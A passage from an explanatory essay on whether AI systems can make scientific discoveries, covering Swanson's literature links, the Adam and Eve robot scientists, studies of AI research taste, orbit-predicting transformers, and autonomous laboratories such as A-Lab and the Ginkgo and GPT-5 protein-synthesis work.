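Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, looked for new discoveries in published papers. In 1986 he connected two groups of medical papers that rarely cited each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers go white and numb in the cold, tend to have thicker blood and stickier platelets. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help them.

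His method is to look for cases where one set of papers connects A with B and another connects B with C. A may then affect C, even though nobody has studied A and C together. Kitano's machine reader would look for similar gaps on a much larger scale.

The fish-oil idea held up fairly well. In a small controlled trial published in 1989, fish oil helped patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but not those whose Raynaud's was caused by another illness. Swanson also linked magnesium deficiency to migraine, and later trials of magnesium had mixed results.

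These were real hypotheses about questions then open, unlike anything BACON or AM produced. But the computer's part was small at first. Swanson used databases to find papers and then read them himself. He and Neil Smalheiser later built Arrowsmith, a program that listed possible linking terms for a person to sort through. Almost any two subjects share some terms, and most of the links don't lead to a useful hypothesis. Someone who knew some medicine had to recognize why blood viscosity was worth following up.

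### Adam and Eve

None of these systems could test an idea on the natural world. Adam, which Ross King's group reported in 2009, was the first well-known machine that could. Its task was to find the genes for "orphan" enzymes in baker's yeast. Biologists knew these enzymes were at work in yeast cells, but not which genes encoded them.

Adam looked for genes that code for similar enzymes in other organisms, then searched the yeast genome for matching sequences. To test a candidate, its robots grew a strain of yeast that lacked the gene, with and without chemicals related to the enzyme's function. If the gene coded for the enzyme, the chemicals should affect this strain and normal yeast differently. Adam compared the growth curves, updated its conclusions and chose further tests. It could start more than 1,000 experiments a day.

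Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and the results supported 12 of them at the usual 5% level of significance. If all 20 had been false, about one would be expected to pass by chance, so Adam's results were clearly better than chance. Its developers then checked some of the work by hand, using purified proteins, and confirmed that three of the genes encode the same enzyme, whose genes biologists had failed to identify for decades. But a search of the literature showed that good evidence already existed for six of the 20 hypotheses. Adam had treated the genes for those enzymes as unknown because its database was incomplete. This made its results less original but more believable, because Adam had in effect passed a rediscovery test, in which a system has to repeat a past discovery without having any record of it.

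Adam's developers gave it a model of yeast metabolism, gene databases, a collection of yeast strains and a single kind of hypothesis to test, but no way to assess whether growth was the right thing to measure.

Eve, its successor, searched for drugs against tropical diseases. Its developers engineered some yeast strains to depend on a parasite's version of an enzyme and others to depend on the human version. A promising compound would slow the strains with the parasite's enzyme but not those with the human one. An ordinary screening robot tests an entire library of compounds. Eve could test more than 10,000 compounds a day, but it didn't have to test a whole library. It could test part of one, learn which chemical features seemed to matter, and use that to choose the next compounds.

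Kitano cites Eve's finding that an experimental cancer drug also blocks an enzyme that malaria parasites need. In 2018 the group reported that triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient once common in toothpaste, acts on the same enzyme. Researchers already knew that triclosan could kill the parasites but thought it worked mainly in another way. Neither compound has become a malaria treatment. Eve sped up an early step in finding drugs, but most candidates fail later, when tested in animals or people.

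### Why the early systems stayed narrow

These systems mostly succeeded where people had already prepared the data, the vocabulary and a way to judge the results, and they did not move far beyond that. BACON did not go on to find new laws of physics, and Adam never came to do research across biology. Kitano similarly describes the early work as limited to a single data set or a specific task.

Haase offers the clearest explanation, at least for AM. A discovery program will soon stop making discoveries unless it can build on its new concepts. AM could turn lists into something like numbers, but its method recognised only certain simple changes to lists. AM could not apply the method to numbers to reach, say, fractions, and used it only once. Another limit, according to Lenat, is that a program experimenting in a simulation based on Newton's physics may rediscover Newton's laws but will never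 find Einstein's.

Another, less flattering explanation is that researchers often stopped investigating once a program had produced a good demonstration. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success in its behaviour but a "methodological failure", because nobody had done the follow-up studies to understand why it worked and why it stopped. Colton adds that programs for inventing mathematical concepts were mostly isolated projects by individuals, while whole teams worked on proving theorems. The failures of a few under-resourced programs are therefore weak evidence that a well-funded one would fail.

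Today's systems also differ in that they learn their representations from data, which removes much of what held AM and BACON back. A language model could read the Traveller rulebooks, so nobody would need to enter 146 concepts to explain the game. The same model can work on steroids or graph theory, which none of the early programs could have done without months of rebuilding.

But a representation that a system learns may still be a bad basis for further discovery. Kambhampati's orbit-predicting model did not find the laws behind the orbits, whereas BACON could derive Kepler's law from a table of data on a few planets. Haase's requirement is also a good test for new systems, because one impressive result would not show that an AI scientist had got past the point where AM stopped. It will have done so if it invents a concept, uses it to make a discovery, and then builds another concept on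 that discovery.

People also still do some of the work that Lenat did each morning, in the Chalmers yeast laboratory and with OpenAI's research intern. Learned representations alone do not make that work unnecessary, but better judgement by the system might.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Sceptics have a poor record too, and not only about brute force in chess. In 1997, soon after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go, but one did so 19 years later.

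A forecasting contest provides better evidence, because nobody could pick out the worst predictions afterwards. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged one with prizes for predicting AI's scores on several tests. The forecasters expected the best program to solve about 13% of a set of difficult problems from school mathematics competitions by mid-2022. It solved 50%, a score they had not expected until 2025.

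The forecasts that proved too cautious were mostly about tasks with fixed rules and a clear score. Once programs began to improve at these tasks, they often improved faster than experts expected. A clear score lets developers measure progress, and in chess and Go that was eventually enough for programs to beat the best human players. The date is still hard to predict even for such tasks, and Simon's chess prediction was thirty years too early.

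Computers have had no way to score discovery in the full sense, which may be why the "discover" part of Simon and Newell's prediction has been harder to satisfy than the "prove" part. There was also little demand for a machine that suggested new questions, since many mathematicians told Colton that they already had all the computer tools they wanted. The history gives good reason to expect surprises in the parts of research that a computer can score. There are few past attempts to automate the choice of question, and in the most ambitious of them, AM, Lenat told the program when it had found the numbers.

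## Can AI choose the right problem?

In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit turns about a hundredth of a degree per century faster than Newton's law of gravitation predicts. He had earlier predicted Neptune by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. He tried the same explanation for Mercury, and astronomers spent decades looking for a planet they called Vulcan, which does not exist. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with general relativity, which describes gravity as a curvature of space and time.

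The story contains most of what makes up research taste. Someone has to notice an anomaly, take it seriously, and judge whether it matters and can be solved yet, which was hard to tell in advance. The Moon also seemed to stray from its predicted path, and the main cause turned out to be the Earth's slightly unsteady spin. Scientists also have to drop a failing explanation, even one that worked very well last time, and sometimes form a new concept when existing ones are not enough.

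Forecasters make different assumptions about AI scientists' taste in problems. Kitano assumes that a machine needs less taste if it can test enough hypotheses. The developers assume that models can learn taste, as they learned to write code. Some sceptics think that current training methods hinder it.

### Wolf's straight-A students

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, draws partly on his own life to make the sceptical argument in *The Einstein AI model*. He recalls that he was always a top student and could predict exam questions, but as a PhD student he found he was a mediocre researcher who could rarely invent an idea that was not in a book. He thinks current models have the same weakness because developers train and test them on questions with known answers. He expects "a country of yes-men on servers" rather than Amodei's country of geniuses. An Einstein, in his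 view, would ask "What if everyone is wrong about this?" even when every textbook disagreed.

Wolf accepts that AI will soon produce at least one proof that people consider much more elegant than those of the best mathematicians. But he regards even AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised expert players, as an excellent answer to a question already defined by the rules of Go. He thinks the equivalent of a truly original scientific question would be inventing Go (Fortune, 2025).

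Some of his evidence is weak. He writes that biologists had regarded CRISPR as a bacterial immune system since the 1980s and took 25 years to think of editing genes with it. Biologists first saw the odd repeated DNA in the 1980s but did not show that it was part of an immune system until 2007, only five years before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier's key paper. The delay was mostly due to missing knowledge, not obedience to textbooks.

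There are better replies to Wolf. Many Nobel-level discoveries answer a question that people already had, as Yamanaka's did, so an AI that never asked a revolutionary question could still make some of them. Developers also train models by trial and error on problems where a program checks the result. This rewards an unexpected method if it works, but not an unexpected question, so it answers only half of Wolf's complaint. Heretical questions are also easy to generate. Anyone can ask a model for a hundred ways in which the textbooks might be wrong about ulcers, and the list would probably include bacteria, but Warren had a reason to pick bacteria. If this reply is right, models are worse at judging which heretical questions to pursue than at proposing them.

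### Ideas on paper and in practice

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research ideas written by humans and by AI. Forty-nine natural language processing researchers each wrote one idea, on topics such as reducing bias or making models more truthful, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A model rewrote all the ideas in one style, and 79 experts then scored them without knowing where they came from. On average, the experts gave the AI's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference that was statistically significant in three tests.

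This counts against Wolf, at least for modest ideas. But 37 of the 49 researchers had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only around the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also barely agreed with one another. When the team used half of them to pick out the best and worst ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the agent generated on each topic were distinct.

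A good idea also has to work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and gave each one an idea at random, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. They spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper, which new reviewers scored blind. The average scores out of 10 changed like this:

| | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
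|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on every measure. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. One possible reason for the fall is that the agent had ranked a large pool of its own ideas and submitted those that looked best, which favours ideas that read well.

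The experiment also gives a rough idea of how long it would take to try everything. One researcher spending 103 hours on each idea would need about ten years to carry out the 200 distinct ideas on a single topic. Agents could do it much faster because the experiments are all computer programs, so Kitano's plan may become practical in such a field. The plan would not help much where testing an idea takes a long clinical trial, as it did with ulcers.

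In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although several were lighter, cheaper ones. They gave agents the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with what people published in the same areas from January to August 2026. Human papers overlap only slightly with each other, so the researchers used that overlap as the human level. The AI proposals' overlap with the human papers was about 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. The agents often chose the same problems as people, for the same reasons, but seldom arrived at the same methods. Collecting up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap.

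A proposal can be good even if it doesn't match other scientists' work. Warren would have done badly on this measure in 1979, because hardly anyone else was working on stomach bacteria. Zhong and colleagues therefore had experts compare proposals and papers blind, and the proposals that resembled no human paper ranked lowest. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were mostly weak ideas, not missed opportunities. This is good evidence about the typical proposal but much weaker evidence about a rare exception, since experts would probably have marked Warren down too.

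### Learning taste from citations

Some researchers now try to train AI models to have scientific taste. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one cited far more than the other. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. A model got credit only if it chose correctly with the papers shown in both orders. Training raised their best model's score from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It did equally well on papers from 2025, published after its training data ended. The improvement also persisted when both papers in a pair were linked to the same academic, so the model had not simply learned to favour famous authors.

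The team then trained a second model to propose ideas that the first would choose. Three other language models chose its ideas over the untrained version's 81.5% of the time, but nobody carried the ideas out, which is a serious omission given the results of the earlier experiment.

The target itself is also a problem. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as the citations it can expect over all future years:

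I(p) = E[c₁] + E[c₂] + E[c₃] + …

where cₜ is the number of new citations in year t. Training can only use the years that have already passed. Suppose one paper gets 40 citations a year for three years and then none, while another gets 2 a year for ten years and then 100 a year. After three years the first leads by 120 to 6, so a model would learn to prefer it. After fifteen years the second leads by 520 to 120. The researchers acknowledge this problem, which is worst for discoveries that take a long time to win recognition.

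A model trained this way learns to predict what other scientists will soon want to read, which partly depends on merit. In one example, the model favoured a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating data, partly because optimisation algorithms stay useful for longer. But the model also predicted which papers would attract attention online, with 86.3% accuracy, which suggests that it had learned about popularity too. A model trained on gastroenterology papers from 1979 would probably have learned to favour papers about stomach acid.

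Reviewers' scores are available sooner than citations but have their own bias. In the 2024 experiment, reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and very weakly with their scores for feasibility (0.10). A model trained on those overall scores would learn to write exciting proposals whether or not they could work.

Researchers can reduce these distortions. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, adjust citations for the year of publication, so that older papers gain no advantage from their age. Their model is still given its research goal. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses experimental results instead of citations, and trains models to predict which of two ideas will score higher on a benchmark. *Predicting Empirical AI Research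 Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) sets models a similar task. Benchmark results depend much less on fashion than citations do, and they arrive quickly. But someone has already chosen the benchmark, so the model learns to predict which method will do better at a task, not whether the task is worth doing.

### Choosing experiments for a problem that people set

Models do much better once people have chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests models on eight tasks based on AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model reads the results and picks the next one. It can use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. Using a separate coding agent separates the model's judgement from its programming skill. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked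 with the same agent. *TasteVal* rates a model's taste as 2 if it matches the best expert's score in half the computing time.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025. This is strong evidence that models can acquire one part of taste. That part probably includes abandoning a failing line of research, because a model that persists with hopeless experiments uses up its time. The quality of the models' final results, measured relative to the experts' results, has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months. Jaffe and Sherburn note that their tasks give quick feedback that is easy to check.

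It is less clear how well models choose before they have any results to learn from. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers and asked them to propose and rank follow-up experiments. Another program then attempted all 415 experiments, and three models judged the results. They considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also non-obvious and beyond the scope of the original paper. The models' top-ranked experiments did better than a random pick, but Kanke could not show that they did better than the experiments the models had listed first.

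This is Level 3 work on King's scale. People still set the goal, as they do for OpenAI's research intern.

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Newton's law makes a good test of whether a model can form a new concept, because the answer is already known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on planets' positions in ten million simulated solar systems. The model, which Kambhampati's argument about lived experience draws on, predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, even in systems that were not in its training data.

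The team then checked whether it had learned anything like Newton's law, in which the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

They trained the network further on some true forces, had it predict others, and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. For one sample of solar systems they got F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance. Each of the five samples produced a different formula, and none was right. When they gave a simple program the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities directly, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

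*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the original team had encoded positions. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began by treating neighbouring bins as unrelated, so it never learned a good map of space. Liu and colleagues used continuous numbers instead and added noise during training, which stopped small errors from building up. Their network then learned the geometry of ellipses, as Kepler had. When they limited it to the two most recent positions, its internal values matched the gravitational forces almost exactly.

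A transformer can represent Newton's concept of force, but this one needed a hint from the researchers. They tried a memory of two positions because they knew that Newton's laws need no more than that, and they found the forces because they knew what to look for. The network with the longer memory made better predictions, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have kept that one, which had learned Kepler's ellipses instead of Newton's forces.

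Language models have been trained on many statements of Newton's law of gravitation, but they may fail to apply it where it is relevant. In a small additional test, Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of 2025 a planet's positions and a few values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces, and asked them to predict the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. Newer models may well do better.

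### Could a machine rediscover general relativity?

Demis Hassabis has proposed a much harder test: whether a system with only the knowledge people had in 1911 can find general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. This is a rediscovery test, and nobody disputes the importance of the answer.

Today's models cannot take the test fairly, because their training data are full of relativity and telling them to ignore it does not remove that knowledge. Someone would have to train a new model on old documents alone. Even then, modern knowledge can leak in. Scanned books often carry the wrong date, and later editions have modern introductions. Developers usually teach a model to answer questions using examples written by modern people or models. The experimenters also know the answer, and they would give much of it away by asking whether gravity might be a matter of geometry. If they run the model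 a thousand times, they may read general relativity into one vague reply, much as Lenat read numbers into AM's lists.

A few groups have trained models only on historical text. One at the University of Zurich has built small models with several cut-off dates, the earliest being 1913. Such models can imitate how people of the time wrote and thought, but nobody has convincingly shown one making a major discovery that came after its cut-off date. Failure by these small models would not prove much, because small models trained on modern text are not good at theoretical physics either. There may also be too little surviving text from before 1911 to train a model as capable as today's best.

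The cut-off date matters too. By 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and had predicted that gravity bends light. A system that read those papers would already have the question. Solving it would still be an astonishing achievement, but an earlier cut-off, perhaps 1906, would better test whether the system could choose the question.

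Wolf suggests testing a model on a recent discovery that it cannot yet know about. Any model whose training ended before the discovery will do, so the test does not need old texts. *IdeaTaste* works roughly this way, although only two of its six models finished training before 2026. Those two matched more of the human ideas than the later models did, so leaked knowledge does not seem to have helped much. But nobody knows yet which 2026 papers will matter most, and a model could do well by anticipating the ordinary ones.

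## Can AI run the experiments?

In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry out most of them. A simple example is PoLARIS, a system for making nanocrystals. Researchers at North Carolina State University and Brown University chose the ingredients and asked for brighter crystals. The system mixed the ingredients in tiny droplets, measured how each batch responded to light, and used the result to adjust the proportions, temperature and reaction time for the next batch. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*.

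This is a closed loop, but people supplied the goal, the ingredients and the measurement. An AI scientist would need a laboratory that can test a much wider range of ideas, including its own.

### The yeast experiments at Chalmers

The yeast laboratory at Chalmers went further, because its software also came up with the hypotheses. The robot was an updated version of Ross King's Eve. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes each step.

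The software started with about 60,000 facts from public databases, such as how yeast behaves when a particular gene is missing. It used these to derive 735 "logic programs", rules that each pick out a group of yeast strains with something in common. It then compared the groups with existing measurements of the amino acids inside thousands of strains. For example, strains that tolerated lithium badly tended to contain less of the amino acid arginine, which suggested testing whether added arginine helps yeast survive lithium.

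A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then turned the hypothesis into a plan. One agent wrote several versions and a second picked the best. After a person had checked the plan for safety, a third agent converted it into a structured file that machines can read. The software compared this file with the original hypothesis, and if something was wrong, the agent redid it up to three times. Other programs worked out which liquid should go into each well of a plastic plate. Robots filled the plate, grew the yeast for 20 hours while measuring its growth, and prepared the cells for a mass spectrometer, which measured the chemicals inside them.

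Finally, the software tested whether the amino acid had changed the effect of the harmful chemical. Leaving out the controls, the statistical model looks like this:

log G = a + bS + cD + dSD

G is the yeast's total growth, S is 1 if the harmful chemical is present and 0 otherwise, and D is the dose of the amino acid. d is zero if the two substances act independently. In one experiment, caffeine alone cut growth by 53.4%, and arginine alone cut it by 2.5% for each millimole per litre. With arginine at one millimole per litre, the two together should have left about 45% of normal growth, but they left about 37% because arginine also made the caffeine more harmful.

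People still prepared the stock solutions and reference samples, sometimes carried plates between machines, and copied files to computers that were not on the network. Brunnsåker and colleagues say the system needed no intellectual input from people beyond setting its scope and limits. By their account, the software selected the highest-weighted hypothesis for each amino acid, so it made more of the decisions than press coverage suggested. That puts the system at about Level 3 on King's scale. But its scope was narrow, and nearly everything it could propose had the form "more of this nutrient will change how yeast copes with that stress".

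### How many of the hypotheses held up

The system's 1,933 hypotheses sound like a great many ideas, but each is just a pairing of one rule with one of 16 amino acids. The numbers shrink quickly once testing begins:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses generated | 1,933 |
| Hypotheses checked | 9, one of them against existing data |
| Predicted effect found, and specific to the substance | 3 |
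| The substance also built up inside the cells, as predicted | 1 |

In the three successes, arginine made caffeine more harmful to yeast, glutamate did the same for a compound called spermine, and aminoadipate partly protected yeast from formic acid. Only the caffeine result fitted the whole hypothesis. Glutamate did not build up inside the cells when the robots added it, so something else probably caused the effect. The lithium idea failed because lithium cut growth by 84.6% and arginine made little difference.

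Six of the nine hypotheses led to a clear effect, but only three of those six effects went in the predicted direction, which is no better than chance. Nine cases are too few to dismiss the method, and the software might still be good at finding substances that interact in either direction. But in each of the first seven experiments, the control amino acid, which the software had chosen because it expected no link, also had a statistically significant effect. Interactions seem to be common in stressed yeast, so finding one is weak evidence that the hypothesis was good.

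The aminoadipate result is the best evidence of autonomy. The software had predicted that glutamate would make formic acid more harmful, but glutamate made it less harmful. The software then looked for chemicals inside the cells that correlated with better growth, and proposed aminoadipate. This was a small but real case of learning from a failed prediction, although aminoadipate was only the highest-ranked compound that the laboratory had in stock. Both aminoadipate and formic acid are very toxic to yeast on their own, which makes the apparent protection harder to interpret.

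These are new but minor facts about yeast. None comes close to Bengt Nordén's standard for a Nobel discovery, and the researchers do not claim otherwise.

More robots would speed up the testing. If the laboratory grew one plate at a time, testing all 1,933 hypotheses would take almost four and a half years. King's planned Genesis system could in principle do it in two days. According to *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), Genesis is planned to control 1,000 miniature culture vessels, and earlier work of this kind added 92 genes and 1,048 interactions to a model of how yeast changes its metabolism. Someone would still have to work out which of the thousands of new interactions were important.

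### Who did the work in other projects

Other projects divide the work between people and machines differently:

| Project | Who chose the question | Who handled the samples | What the tests showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coscientist, 2023 | People | A robot, with some help | It could carry out two known types of reaction |
| Robin, 2025 | People chose the disease, Robin the approach | People | A glaucoma drug helped retinal cells in a dish |
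| OpenAI and Ginkgo, 2026 | People | Robots, which people supplied | A protein cost 40% less to make |
| Claude's protein designs, 2026 | People | Outside laboratories | 354 of 1,320 designs stuck to their targets |

Coscientist, a Carnegie Mellon system, used GPT-4 to look up reaction conditions, choose reagents and write code for a liquid-handling robot. When its code for a heating device failed, it consulted the manual and fixed the mistake. Chemical analysis confirmed that the intended products had formed. The reactions belong to a family whose pioneers won the Nobel Prize in 2010, so the chemistry was not new. Coscientist was important because it showed that a general-purpose language model could operate laboratory equipment.

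Researchers asked FutureHouse's Robin for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. People tested its first suggestions, Robin analysed the results, and it eventually recommended ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. According to *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), Robin's data-analysis agent could handle only two types of data and gave reliable results only with prompts that experts had designed.

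Robin's developers stress that its proposals remain hypotheses until they have undergone preclinical and clinical testing, Clinical Laboratory International reports. The computational biologist Olivier Elemento says that the confirmed hypotheses from Robin and Google's co-scientist mostly recombine published facts. Don Swanson's fish-oil idea did the same, and it helped some patients. If ripasudil turned out to preserve people's sight, it would be valuable to patients, but it would be weak evidence that AI can form the kind of new concept that some Nobel-level discoveries need.

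OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave GPT-5 many more robots and a narrower question. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using machinery extracted from bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and Ginkgo's robots tested 29,527 of them in six months. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the cost of a standard fluorescent protein fell from the previous record of $698 a gram to $422.

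People produced a good part of this improvement. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions, prepared better bacterial extract and switched to a different DNA design. Their protocol also fixed the amounts of extract and DNA at lower levels than in the earlier recipe, where they had made up over 90% of the cost. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that these reductions account for 40–50% of the saving per gram. GPT-5 deserves some credit for that part too, because using less extract lowers the cost per gram only if the mixture still makes enough protein. The results also improved sharply after the staff gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record, although it had already suggested some of that paper's key ingredients. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, a standard test detected only six.

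Anthropic's staff chose the protein targets, and Claude ran specialist design programs for a day or two without further scientific guidance. About 27% of its designs stuck to their targets, compared with a usual 10–15%, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets, but none of its 90 designs for the other, a protein with a smooth surface, was confirmed to work. Adaptyv, one of the two outside laboratories, tested the designs without knowing which Claude model had made them. It sells such testing and would like AI agents as customers, but it had no obvious way to favour one design over another.

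Adaptyv calls the experiment "open-loop" because Claude did not get the results back and try again. The experiment is good evidence that Claude can design proteins, but it did not test whether Claude can learn from failed designs.

### The dispute over A-Lab

In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory for inorganic materials, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. People had chosen the targets from lists of materials that computers predicted would be stable. A-Lab's software generated recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders. An X-ray instrument then recorded a pattern from each product, and the software compared it with the target's expected pattern. If the product was wrong, the software changed the recipe.

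The following year a group including the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave went through the products one by one and concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. In some cases, the software had matched the X-ray patterns badly. In others it had assigned each element its own position in the crystal, although different elements can share one. Such a disordered crystal is often a material chemists already know. Gerbrand Ceder, who helped lead the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

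It did show that robots can mix and heat powders for 17 days. But the loop also depends on software identifying the products correctly, and that step went wrong. If the software records a failure as a success, it stops looking for a better recipe or uses the false result to plan the next one. Running the robots faster would only produce more of these errors.

AI's analysis of experimental results can improve. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, given raw files from a contract laboratory's chemical tests, estimated the sample's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. Claude first reported that four signals had disappeared, then corrected the number to two. But the sample was routine, and an unfamiliar crystal would better test whether software can now avoid A-Lab's mistakes.

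### Whether faster laboratories would be enough

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that in much of life science "the bottleneck is iteration", and that autonomous laboratories will remove it. An AI scientist would not need its own robots, because it could use a cloud laboratory like Ginkgo's, which customers control over the internet. Adaptyv estimates that anyone can now run a protein design campaign from a laptop in a few weeks for a couple of thousand dollars, whereas a few years ago it would have taken a whole laboratory a year.

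AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is the best evidence so far that machines can manage long experiments. It plans the work and coordinates more than 20 types of instrument. In one test, it wrote data into DNA and read it back without error, which took 11,382 instrument operations (中村, 2026, *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*). People only restocked supplies and maintained the machines. In another, it ran several procedures at once and finished 3.2 times faster, according to Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026). However, all of this work involved DNA and used equipment that people had prepared for the purpose.

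Simulation could remove even more of the delay, since a good enough computer model of a cell would make many experiments unnecessary. Simulations already help choose what to test, but they are far from replacing the tests. Claude screened its protein designs by computer before anyone made them, and 73% still failed to bind their targets. *Scaling Science* (2026) warns that software for predicting protein structures struggles with flexible regions, such as parts of antibodies, and can reinforce its own biases if nobody checks it against experiments.

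A different objection is that laboratory work depends on tacit skill, which people acquire by practice and find hard to write down. Ginkgo's robots ran into this early on, when GPT-5 noted that supposedly identical mixtures were giving results that varied by more than 40%. The staff found that some solutions were too concentrated for the robots to dispense accurately and that others formed solid particles. They diluted some, changed the acidity of another, and brought the typical variation down to 17%. The uncertainty in an average of n repeats is roughly

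uncertainty = variation / √n

so at 40% variation the robots would have needed five or six times as many repeats to get equally precise results. A few people who knew how to handle liquids were therefore worth several extra laboratories.

Once the staff had found the better solutions, they could write them into the protocol for every later experiment. Tacit skill is therefore a smaller obstacle to repeating an experiment than to setting up a new one. But important discoveries often need new experiments, and even OpenAI says laboratory work still involves practical details that require experienced operators. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a system called AutoLabs turns a scientist's goal into robot instructions and checks them for errors. Its robot could fully carry out only two of five test experiments, according to *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the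 loop* in R&D World.

Duncan Haldane's doubt about accidental discoveries applies here too. A robot that measures only the glow of a fluorescent protein will miss anything that does not glow. But an automated laboratory can keep better records of its accidents than people do. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some mixtures stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20, an accident much like the one that helped Barry Marshall. In the later rounds, GPT-5 received the actual incubation times with the results, so it could have detected any effect of the delay. Measuring more things also helps. The Chalmers software could propose aminoadipate only because the mass spectrometer had recorded many chemicals that were not part of the original hypothesis.

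Cost and equipment will probably limit autonomous laboratories for longer. Smith and colleagues point out that such laboratories spend most of their money on materials, not staff, so replacing people saves less than it might seem. GPT-5 also suggested several enzymes that the team left out because it could not buy them. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes closed-loop robotic systems as still specialised to the fields they were built for. A cloud laboratory can add instruments, but it has little reason to buy one needed only to test a single unusual hypothesis.

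### Slow and partial answers

Marinka Zitnik points out that an AI scientist has to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback, and that each test in biomedicine gives only part of the answer. This argument would hold even if robots were cheap and skilful.

Robots can reduce the noise by repeating experiments, but they do much less to reduce the delay. Even when thousands of tests run at once, each round has to wait for the results of the last. GPT-5 tested nearly 30,000 mixtures in six rounds, so it had only five chances to use the results of a full round to improve the next. However many robots it owns, a laboratory can run at most 438 rounds a year if each yeast culture takes 20 hours, and only one if a treatment takes a year to show its effect.

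Current language models also make limited use of feedback. Earlier studies disagreed about whether they learn from laboratory results at all. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested this on experiments that switch genes off or alter them to find the ones that matter for some process. Every language model did worse when the researchers hid which earlier choices had succeeded, so the models were learning something from the results. But they gained less from feedback than a model the researchers had trained specifically for the task. Better training could therefore help models learn more from each round of experiments, which matters most when rounds are slow.

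Quick laboratory tests only partly show whether a drug works, and the remaining tests are harder to speed up. A protein drug must first bind to its target. Later steps include staying stable, having the right effect in living cells, and being safe and effective in patients, and Adaptyv expects each to be harder than the last. A laboratory can find out in days whether ripasudil helps retinal cells clear away debris, but finding out whether it saves patients' sight requires a long trial.

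## How much Nobel-winning science depended on new instruments

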